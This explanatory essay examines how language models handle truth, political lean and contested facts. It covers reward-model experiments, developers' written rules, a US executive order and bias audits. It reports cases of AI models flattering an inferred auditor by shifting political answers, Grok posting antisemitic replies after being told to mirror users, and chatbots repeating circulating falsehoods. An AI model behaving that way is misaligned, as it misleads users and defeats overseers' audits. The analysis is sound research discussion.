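Training a model on accurate answers instead of survey answers keeps the public's mistakes out of it, but the model can still make other errors on contested questions. Training for truth might tilt it towards one political side, even on questions that evidence can't settle. The model may also give one answer with full confidence when good sources disagree. Researchers have looked for both problems, and experiments on conspiracy theories suggest what people lose if a model repeats a false belief instead of rebutting it.

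### Training for truth and political lean

Developers often train an assistant to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that rates its replies. The reward model is usually trained to favor helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so if the assistant leans left politically, it is hard to tell which of the three goals caused it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to isolate truthfulness by building reward models that learned only to prefer true statements to false ones.

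They used four sources of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, a set of science questions, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They searched all four for political content, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. They then trained Pythia, a family of open models whose pretraining data are public, at three sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset five times, on different random portions of the data.

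To test for political lean, they had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth. A model that had learned only to detect truth should score the two about equally. Yet the left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size.

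If each of the 12 combinations independently had an even chance of leaning left or right, at least 11 would lean left about 0.3% of the time. But all 12 use the same test statements and start from just three pretrained models, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent experiments would.

Three existing reward models, trained by other developers on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left. In a regression on the reward scores, the coefficient for a right-leaning statement was −0.516 for these models and −0.050 for the truth-trained ones. The lean from truth training therefore looks small, though the comparison is rough because reward scores have no natural unit. Neither figure is an average across topics, because the regression also lets the lean vary by topic. If the regression was set up in the usual way, −0.050 is the lean on one baseline topic, and the lean on any other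 topic is −0.050 plus that topic's own coefficient.

| Topic | Topic's own coefficient (truth-trained models) | Lean on the topic (positive favours the right) |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.182 | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 |
| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Minimum wage | +0.036 | −0.014 |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 |

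The truth-trained models preferred the right-leaning statements on the death penalty and slightly preferred them on taxation. The ordinary reward models also preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation.

### Whether the facts favour one side

A model's left lean would not be a fault if the left were more often correct about the facts. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model corrects false claims about climate change and vaccines, which are more common on the far right, and a harmless one gives weight to fairness and avoiding harm, which he regards as mainly progressive values. He suggests that the lean Fulay and colleagues found probably comes from models acknowledging scientific consensus.

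The argument is sound for a model that corrects climate denial, but it fits the topics in the table poorly. If scientific consensus caused the lean, climate change should show it most clearly, but its coefficient was close to zero and not statistically significant. The largest lean was on labor unions, where much of the dispute is about how to weigh workers' bargaining power against costs to employers and consumers.

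However, the explanation is hard to rule out because many of the test statements mix a policy with an empirical claim. For example, one left-leaning statement says that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and its right-leaning counterpart says that subsidies distort the market. A model that learned about these subjects in pretraining might reasonably judge one claim better supported than the other. Fulay and colleagues did not separate the empirical claims from the value judgments, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributes.

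Economics allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare a model's answers with published results. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each of which gives the direction of an effect, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. Four language models, which did not see the results, labelled the direction that a supporter of government intervention would expect and the direction that a supporter of free markets would expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 of these, and 57.7% of those 878 results matched the interventionist one. The evidence in this sample therefore modestly favoured the interventionist side, though the split may partly reflect which questions economists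 choose to study.

Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the direction of each effect. On average, the models correctly predicted 70.3% of the findings that supported the interventionist side and 59.8% of those that supported the market side. Seventeen of the 20 did better on interventionist-side findings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were among the exceptions, doing slightly better on market-side findings. When Lee and colleagues matched the two groups of findings by topic and difficulty, the average gap shrank only from 10.5 percentage points to 9.5.

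They interpret the gap as ideological distortion, but the models may simply have learned how often each side is right. Suppose that a model knows the answer for 30% of the findings and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist side 57.7% of the time. If we ignore null and mixed results, it will be right on

$$0.3+0.7\times0.577\approx 70.4\%$$

of the interventionist-side findings and $0.3+0.7\times0.423\approx 59.6\%$ of the market-side ones. These are almost exactly the averages that Lee and colleagues observed.

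Guessing of this kind would produce equal numbers of errors in each direction, so an imbalance would indicate a further lean. Errors in the interventionist direction outnumbered errors in the market direction by an average of 2.3% of all errors among the closed commercial models and 7.3% among the open models. Some lean therefore seems to remain beyond what the evidence would justify, but it is much smaller than the gap in accuracy suggests.

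### Artefacts and associations from pretraining

Fulay and colleagues also tested whether writing style could explain the models' political lean. If both false statements and right-leaning statements contain "not" more often, a reward model could score right-leaning statements lower because of their wording. They trained a simple classifier that uses only runs of up to three words and gave it the same political statements. When trained on the facts written by language models, its lean was similar to that of the reward models, so style may explain the lean on that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

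The political statements may themselves be biased. When Fulay and colleagues had a small model judge each statement's ideology, it gave left-leaning statements an average 0.81 probability of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 0.65 probability of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements express conservative ideas in language more typical of the left. GPT-3.5 may have written the left-leaning statements more naturally, and a reward model could respond to that difference even if the three-word classifier misses it.

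Pythia may also have learned political associations before Fulay and colleagues trained it on truth. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify about 175,000 documents sampled from the Pile, Pythia's pretraining data. The models labeled 4.5% as left-leaning and 1.8% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. Every other training collection they examined leaned the same way. Their classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratio may be higher.

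Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in each collection with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy areas. The average correlation was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. They note that a correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model.

A second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), shows that a reward model can keep values from its pretraining. The researchers had ten reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations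 of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, and it persisted in reward models they trained themselves with identical data and settings.

Their subject was personal achievement and relationships rather than party politics, but the mechanism could operate in Pythia too. Perhaps careful factual writing on the web tends to appear alongside left-leaning views, so a model trained to reward such writing also rewards those views. All of the truth-trained models came from the Pythia family, so the experiment can't show whether the result comes from truth training or from something particular to Pythia.

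A useful control would be to train the same models with the true and false labels swapped. If the models then leaned right, the lean would depend on something they associate with truth. If they still leaned left, it would have to come from something else, such as the pretrained model or the wording of the test statements. Later work has mostly tested parts of the explanation instead of repeating the experiment, and the models involved are several generations old. Fulay and colleagues studied only reward models, so their results don't show how far an assistant trained with such a model would move.

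The political lean measured in a finished assistant may partly be its adjustment to the sort of person who usually gives it political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that all leaned left on three standard tests. When the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, the models shifted strongly to the right, and those that started furthest left shifted most. Companies' own tests of political balance could be affected in the same way.

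Even a small political lean matters to a developer who wants a model to give one correct answer to factual questions and to reflect the public's distribution of views on questions of value. The truth-trained models had seen almost no political content, yet their scores for political statements still favoured one side. The developer would have to recheck the answers to value questions after each round of truth training, because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of question.

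### Certainty where sources disagree

A model can avoid taking a political side and still mislead people by giving only one answer to a question that has several defensible ones. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database where editors can record competing values for the same fact. They argue that a factual question can have more than one legitimate answer, depending on which sources and authorities a person recognises. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting the models reason before answering hurt more often than it helped.

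They compare this with the failure to represent people that motivates pluralism on matters of opinion. The comparison is persuasive for a contested border, where people disagree about who has the authority to decide. It is weaker for a question that evidence can answer because, as Hand argued about schools, disagreement alone doesn't make a question open.

Models may also leave out a second account because they remember it poorly or not at all. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which web sources disagree, keeping a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts. They asked 32 models to answer from memory. The best, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters gave both on an average of about 5% of the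 questions.

Pan and colleagues also counted the documents supporting each account. Exposure to the more common account often helped models recall the fact at all, while exposure to the rarer account was more often associated with recalling both accounts. One would expect this from pretraining, and a model that gives only one answer omits the rarer account.

But a complete answer by their standard isn't always more truthful. In one of their examples, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Biographers generally say she was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th, so a model that replied only "26 August" would be correct, but Pan and colleagues would score its answer as partial. Reporting both dates helps if the model also says which is better supported and why some sources give the other.

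*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), on differing accounts of history, distinguishes disagreement about whether a war was justified from disagreement about how many people died in it. If one source reports 15,000 deaths and another 1,500, a model that averaged them would give 8,250, which neither source supports. A model should instead report that the sources disagree, without implying that both numbers are equally credible, and it should not treat demonstrable pseudohistory the same way.

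### Measuring how models handle conflicting documents

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so they often retrieve conflicting sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how models handle these conflicts. A language model splits a reply into separate claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, so a reply with six claims, four of them in conflict, scores 0.67. A second score averages the share of contradicting documents for each claim. A claim that nine documents support and one contradicts contributes 0.1. Lower is better on both scores.

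A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports part of it, which rewards answers that include sensible qualifications. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. Some of the documents it retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. A reply that recommended vaccination in general but mentioned these exceptions would have agreed with all the documents. The labeling identified conflicts correctly in 93% of 2,293 test cases.

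Liu and colleagues then asked three models to write a short report on each of 100 questions, using web pages that disagreed on the answer. With a plain instruction, between 51% and 54% of the claims were in conflict. Asking the models to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered the share by one or two percentage points. A longer set of rules about hedging and naming sources did no better overall and worsened one model's score.

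Some of this apparent resistance to instructions may come from how the score is calculated. If a report says that one source found an effect and another found none, the method may extract two claims, each of which conflicts with the other source. The score then counts an accurate description of the disagreement as false certainty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their results suggestive. The finding that half of the claims are in conflict is therefore better read as a sign that simple instructions have little effect than as a measure of how often models mislead.

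The method was more clearly useful for giving models feedback. Liu and colleagues gave four models the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with ten web documents per question, told them where their first answers conflicted with the documents, and let them answer again. Accuracy rose by one to four points. A prompt that asked for evidence-aware answers gave a smaller gain in every case. On the questions with detected conflicts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

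In one case, the method turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The model first said that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, although importing and selling it are not, but changed its answer because several official-looking documents said that chewing it was illegal. ConflictScore treats every document equally, so a widely copied mistake can outweigh an accurate source, just as a common misconception can when counting how many people hold a view. When the researchers had one model rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

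### Answering a conspiracy theory

When the evidence is clear and the user holds a false belief, the assistant has to decide whether to reflect the belief or challenge it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied the effect of challenging it. American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model restated the theory in a sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues analysed only participants whose first rating was 50 or above.

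An earlier study by the same three researchers found that such conversations reduce belief. To find out why, they changed one feature at a time in new experiments. The first had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation with evidence | 10.9 |
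| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Warning that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation with evidence | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

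Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The AI in that condition still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In the second experiment, among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% of those who had the standard conversation ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about something else.

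To see what the evidence consisted of, the researchers had language models extract and classify the claims in the AI's messages. In the first experiment, 47% were specific empirical claims, such as that the flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. The AI made about 13 such claims per conversation in the conditions that allowed evidence, and fewer than one when evidence wasn't allowed. Many of the other claims were background that didn't bear on whether the theory was true. A smaller group were inferences, such as that faking the landings would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years.

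Beliefs changed more in conversations that contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and empathy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other strategies. This part of the analysis is observational, and the instruction to avoid evidence removed specific facts, citations and reasoning together, so the experiments don't establish which of these matters most. Comparisons between conditions in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so tone or framing may have smaller effects that went undetected.

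Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly. Some may have lowered their rating out of politeness to the researchers, although the earlier study found that the change lasted two months. If people endorsed these theories only to show loyalty to a group, specific evidence about flags and steel would be unlikely to change their ratings. The results therefore suggest that many participants sincerely believed their theory, which fits Berinsky's conclusion about political rumours. People who trusted AI more changed their ratings more, but those with low trust still changed theirs by about 11 points more than a comparison group did.

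The AI argued against whichever theory a participant named, but Costello and colleagues note that some conspiracies are real. Reducing belief in a theory is an improvement only when the theory is false, so an assistant used this way would have to judge the evidence before choosing a side.

A model matched to the public wouldn't make that judgment. In about one conversation in eight, going by Hamilton's survey, it would agree with someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked. In most of the others it would say the landings happened, but survey answers don't include reasons. A denial without reasons most resembles the condition in which the AI rejected the theory without evidence, which reduced belief by only about a third as much as the standard conversation did. The AI didn't agree with the participant in any condition, so the experiments don't show whether hearing the theory confirmed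 would strengthen people's belief in it.

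## Written rules and tests for deployed chatbots

Developers train assistants to follow written descriptions of good behaviour, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec and Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Both documents call for well-supported answers on questions of fact and balance on disputed questions of value. Neither calls for a general assistant to give each answer as often as people in a population do. This approach resembles the proposal to match populations only on values, except that the assistant describes the range of views in each reply instead of sampling one.

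### From documents to models

Anthropic began training models on written principles in 2022. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), a review of developers' published rules, describes two phases of this method. The model first criticises and revises its own replies using the principles, and engineers train it on the revised versions. It then picks which of two replies better fits the principles, and engineers reward it for replies like the ones it picked. Like other training on single replies, this tends to narrow the variety of a model's answers.

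OpenAI wrote its rules mainly for human readers. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), the rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. OpenAI says the models fall short partly because training may lag behind a new rule or teach something unintended, and because it can't cover every situation. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, but they warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect their ideals. A published rule is therefore better evidence of what a company wants than of what its chatbot does.

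### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganised the rules around five values, listed in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the text similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases.

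The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* divided questions by type. "Is the Earth flat?" is a factual question, so the assistant should use reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. "Should euthanasia be legal?" is a moral question, so the assistant should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If someone asks whether slavery should be legal, the assistant should state clearly that slavery is wrong. Hand's criterion for schools also treats some moral questions as settled.

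OpenAI has another rule for topics with several perspectives, under which the assistant should divide its attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 37% of Americans chose the creationist account of human origins, which has essentially no scientific support. A reply that gave equal weight to public acceptance and evidence would spend nearly a fifth of its length on creationism. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, because its rule for factual questions favours the evidence, but it did not explain whose acceptance counts. If it meant acceptance among experts, the two measures would rarely conflict.

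The Spec's sample reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy shows how hard it is to answer questions that mix facts and values. The reply says that higher taxes could bring in revenue and that supporters see them as fair, while opponents claim they could discourage investment or drive capital abroad. Fairness is a matter of values, but the effect on investment is an empirical question, and the reply presents it as one side's claim without estimating its size. A user would learn what each side argues but not which claims the evidence supports.

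OpenAI also warned against false neutrality. The assistant should answer directly when a question has no valid opposing view, such as OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The assistant may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not try to persuade the user. This restriction probably makes the assistant only slightly less effective at reducing false beliefs. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI told only to inform people reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as the standard conversation did.

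Another rule, on flattery, is that the factual content of a reply should not change with how a user phrases an objective question. A model matched to survey answers would break this rule, because people's answers depend on the format of the question, as Pew found when it asked about human origins in two ways.

The closest the 2025 Spec comes to sampling is an example in which a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and an acceptable reply jokingly announces the result of an imaginary coin toss. That user knows the answer came from chance, but someone who asks a population-matched assistant a question normally would not.

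### Stating uncertainty

The October 2025 Spec ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If 60% of the public holds a false belief, a model matched to public opinion gives a confident wrong answer in 60% of its replies.

The order alone doesn't tell a model when to hedge. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point and a hedged right answer earns 0.8. No answer earns nothing, a hedged wrong answer loses 1 point and a confident wrong answer loses 3. If $p$ is the model's probability of being right, hedging beats silence when

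$$0.8p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.56,$$

and a confident answer beats a hedged one when

$$p-3(1-p) > 0.8p-(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.91.$$

Larger penalties for errors would raise both thresholds. OpenAI told the assistant to consider how much harm a wrong answer could do, from slight embarrassment to physical injury. Rudner thought scientists make this kind of judgment when they accept a hypothesis, but the model must make it again for each user.

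Under the Spec, the assistant should also use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This makes replies easier to read but loses information. If the assistant said a batch of vaccine was "probably clean", Jeffrey's vet and physician would get the same message, and neither could check the probability against a threshold. An auditor would also find it hard to test whether the phrase is calibrated to the truth without first deciding what range of probabilities "probably" covers.

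In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters for common misconceptions. For example, a user who asks how long knuckle cracking takes to cause arthritis already assumes that it does, and an assistant that only answers the question as asked confirms the misconception.

### Anthropic's constitution

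Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be truthful, which they define as sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true. In the terms used in *Truthful AI*, this is honesty rather than truthfulness, because a model could meet the standard while sincerely mistaken. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to be calibrated, which closes much of the gap between the two. Its uncertainty should be based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies". A model that followed both rules could still be wrong, but it could not give a popular myth a high probability merely because many people believe it.

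OpenAI's 2025 rule directs the assistant to reliable sources, while Anthropic's gives more weight to Claude's own assessment of the evidence. An assistant that defers to a usually reliable source repeats that source's mistakes. A model that trusts its own reading of the evidence may misunderstand a study and reject a sound consensus, and it may do so in every conversation on the subject. The constitution allows Claude to disagree with experts if it has good reason, so the rule depends on how well Claude can judge when it does.

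Askell and colleagues also rule out deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice" and treat as a breach of honesty. But they want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that even a slight push in one direction could make opinion more uniform. Pluralists share this worry, but Askell and colleagues respond by asking Claude to help people reason for themselves, which doesn't require its answers to vary in line with public opinion.

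Askell and colleagues use tarot as an example of a topic where a question may need no verdict. If someone asks what a card means, Claude can explain its meaning within tarot without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes the assumption clear, and the user can still ask Claude directly whether tarot works. The TruthfulQA standard is stricter and makes no such exception for astrology. The exception seems reasonable if the user understands the framework. It is riskier for alternative medicine, where they call for care because of the potential harm. Someone who asks which herb treats an infection probably wants a cure, whatever tradition the question comes from.

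The constitution distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which the user and the model both know don't express the model's own view. A persuasive essay or a role in a play is performative, and so would be the answers of a simulated survey respondent who thinks the Earth is flat. OpenAI uses a similar test. In one of its examples, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the assistant supplies them because the user doesn't expect them to be true. Either company's rules would therefore let an assistant imitate a misinformed public for a researcher.

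The companies differ more on what a business may do when it builds a product on their models.

| Issue | OpenAI (October 2025) | Askell and colleagues (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled question of fact | Rely on reliable sources and favour the best-supported position | Assert only what Claude believes, with confidence based on the evidence |
| Disputed question of value | Usually describe the context and main views without taking a stance | Offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting a view |
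| Example | A direct answer on a flat Earth, several perspectives on euthanasia | Explain a tarot card within tarot, and assess tarot itself if asked |
| Wording of uncertainty | Everyday phrases, with percentages only on request | No more or less confidence than Claude has |
| Simulated or fictional speakers | Allowed | Allowed, as performative assertion |
| A business that wants users to receive false information | Developers can override truthfulness explicitly, but misleading people may break usage policies | Not allowed if the information could deceive users |

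OpenAI's Model Spec treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. For example, a developer can tell the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A developer who secretly made an assistant's answers match the beliefs of a misinformed public would seem to comply with the Model Spec but might break OpenAI's usage policies. Under Anthropic's rules, a business could give such answers only if users understood that they were simulated.

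### Rules at other companies

Google wants its Gemini app to respond with a range of views when a user asks for its opinion without sharing their own, which is closer to Overton pluralism than to distributional pluralism. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to explain both sides of contentious issues. Neither company's statement gives much detail on how a model should recognise a question with only one defensible answer.

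xAI publishes the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change that had been active for about 16 hours. Among other things, it told Grok to take in the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. This wasn't distributional matching, since Grok copied the people it was talking to and nobody had measured what the wider public thought. But it shows what can go wrong when a chatbot takes its views from whoever happens to be writing.

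### A standard for truth and who would enforce it

Developers wrote these rules for themselves, whereas *Truthful AI* had argued in 2021 for standards that would apply to AI systems in general. Evans and colleagues wanted institutions to check systems before and after release. They also wanted a higher standard than the law sets for people, who are usually free to say false things by mistake. The main danger they saw was that political interests could capture the institutions that decide what is true and use them for censorship or propaganda.

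US President Trump took a step towards such a standard on 23 July 2025 by signing the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

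Taken alone, the truth-seeking principle rules out matching on questions of fact, and it is close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. The order and the October 2025 Spec also share an example. The order criticizes a model for saying that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and OpenAI's sample answer in the Spec is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be acceptable.

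In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing rules, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as a model's usage policy and a summary of its training and known limits. Agencies also need a way for users to report replies that break the principles. The office relied mostly on this paperwork and didn't set an accuracy test that every model must pass. A vendor can therefore comply by documenting its methods, and an agency could learn much about how a company tried to avoid bias without learning how often its model is wrong.

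Critics object to the neutrality principle in particular. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and none from the right, so a developer might reasonably conclude that only left-wing bias is risky. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the government was using its purchasing power to push companies towards its own views. Defenders can reply that a government may choose what it buys and that the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. This reply is strongest for a tool that only civil servants use, and weaker if companies find it cheaper to maintain one model for everyone and adjust it to suit their largest customer.

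The two principles can also conflict. Accurate replies about vaccines or election fraud will please one party more than the other, so an official who measures neutrality by comparing the parties' reactions would rate those replies as less neutral. The order doesn't name an independent body to decide which principle has been broken.

### When an official page and the literature part

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC now called that "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism, and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. It kept the old statement as a heading with an asterisk, explaining in a footnote that it had done so because of an agreement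 with the chair of the Senate health committee. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change.

The research on vaccines and autism had not changed. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that those vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. An increase of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with the data. A 2014 analysis that combined studies of more than 1.2 million children also found no link. In December 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed the more recent evidence and again found no causal connection.

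The CDC's new wording relied on the fact that no study can show an effect is exactly zero, so someone can always claim that a possibility remains. By the same reasoning, the claim that mobile phones don't cause baldness is not evidence-based. The page made a better point when it said that researchers have studied the measles vaccine far more than some other infant vaccines. But the broader evidence doesn't suggest a hidden effect either. A 2025 Danish study of about 1.2 million children found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines. An accurate assistant could mention that some vaccines have been studied less and still answer the question with a clear no.

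Rules that depend on trusted institutions work poorly in this case. OpenAI's phrase "reliable sources" would normally include the CDC, and a developer who had put the agency on a list of trusted publishers would have to remove it or accept the new text. The 2025 Spec also includes a preference for the strongest scientific support, and an assistant that puts that clause first would follow the research and answer correctly. The constitution covers the case directly by telling Claude to follow the evidence even when an official scientific body disagrees. The federal order is less clear. It requires scientific inquiry, but the agency judging the reply may be one whose own website contradicts the research.

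An assistant that searches the web might retrieve ten pages, one of them the CDC's. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so it would mark a flat denial of a link as contradicted by one document in ten. The assistant would do better to tell the user that the CDC changed its page, but not because of new research, and to report what the large studies found. This would also explain to people who have seen the page why the chatbot disagrees with it.

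The change also allows an unusually clean test of chatbots. An auditor could ask the same question with web search switched on and off, and name the CDC in some versions but not in others. An answer that moved towards the new text only when the model could search would probably reflect deference to the page, while one that moved whenever the question mentioned the CDC would reflect deference to the agency's name.

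### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's political bias test, published in October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five versions of a question, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias.

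The second figure is less impressive than it appears because it is a share of all replies, including recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerns politics, 0.01% of all replies equals 1% of the political ones. The test also measures tone and coverage, not accuracy. A reply that presented two equal sides on whether vaccines cause autism would be wrong, but it might do well on all five measures.

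Anthropic published its test a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an explanation of why the Democratic approach to healthcare is superior and one of why the Republican approach is. A grading model checked whether a chatbot helped equally well with both, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides equally in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

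Paired prompts are a good way to detect favouritism because the grader can compare two replies to the same request without deciding which side is right. For the same reason, they can't detect falsehood. A chatbot that wrote an equally polished essay for each side of a settled scientific question would get full marks, and one that added a correction to the false side might lose some. The test suits questions like the healthcare one, where the disagreement is partly about values. A company that optimised its model for this score on all questions would be training it to give false balance on settled ones.

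OpenAI released another suite, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It is meant to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of scenarios, so it can show whether a model follows the rules on accuracy and flattery as well as those on balance. OpenAI reported broad improvement over successive models, and noted that a small part of it came from judging older models by newer rules. The suite measures compliance with the Spec, so it shares any weakness in the rules. For example, its scores can't settle how much attention a popular but unsupported view deserves if the Spec doesn't.

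### Independent tests

Outside researchers have come closer to measuring truthfulness because they compare replies with an external answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tested ten leading chatbots on false claims then circulating online. It tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from someone trying to spread it. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of replies, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Some of the increase in repeated false claims probably came from chatbots answering questions they used to avoid.

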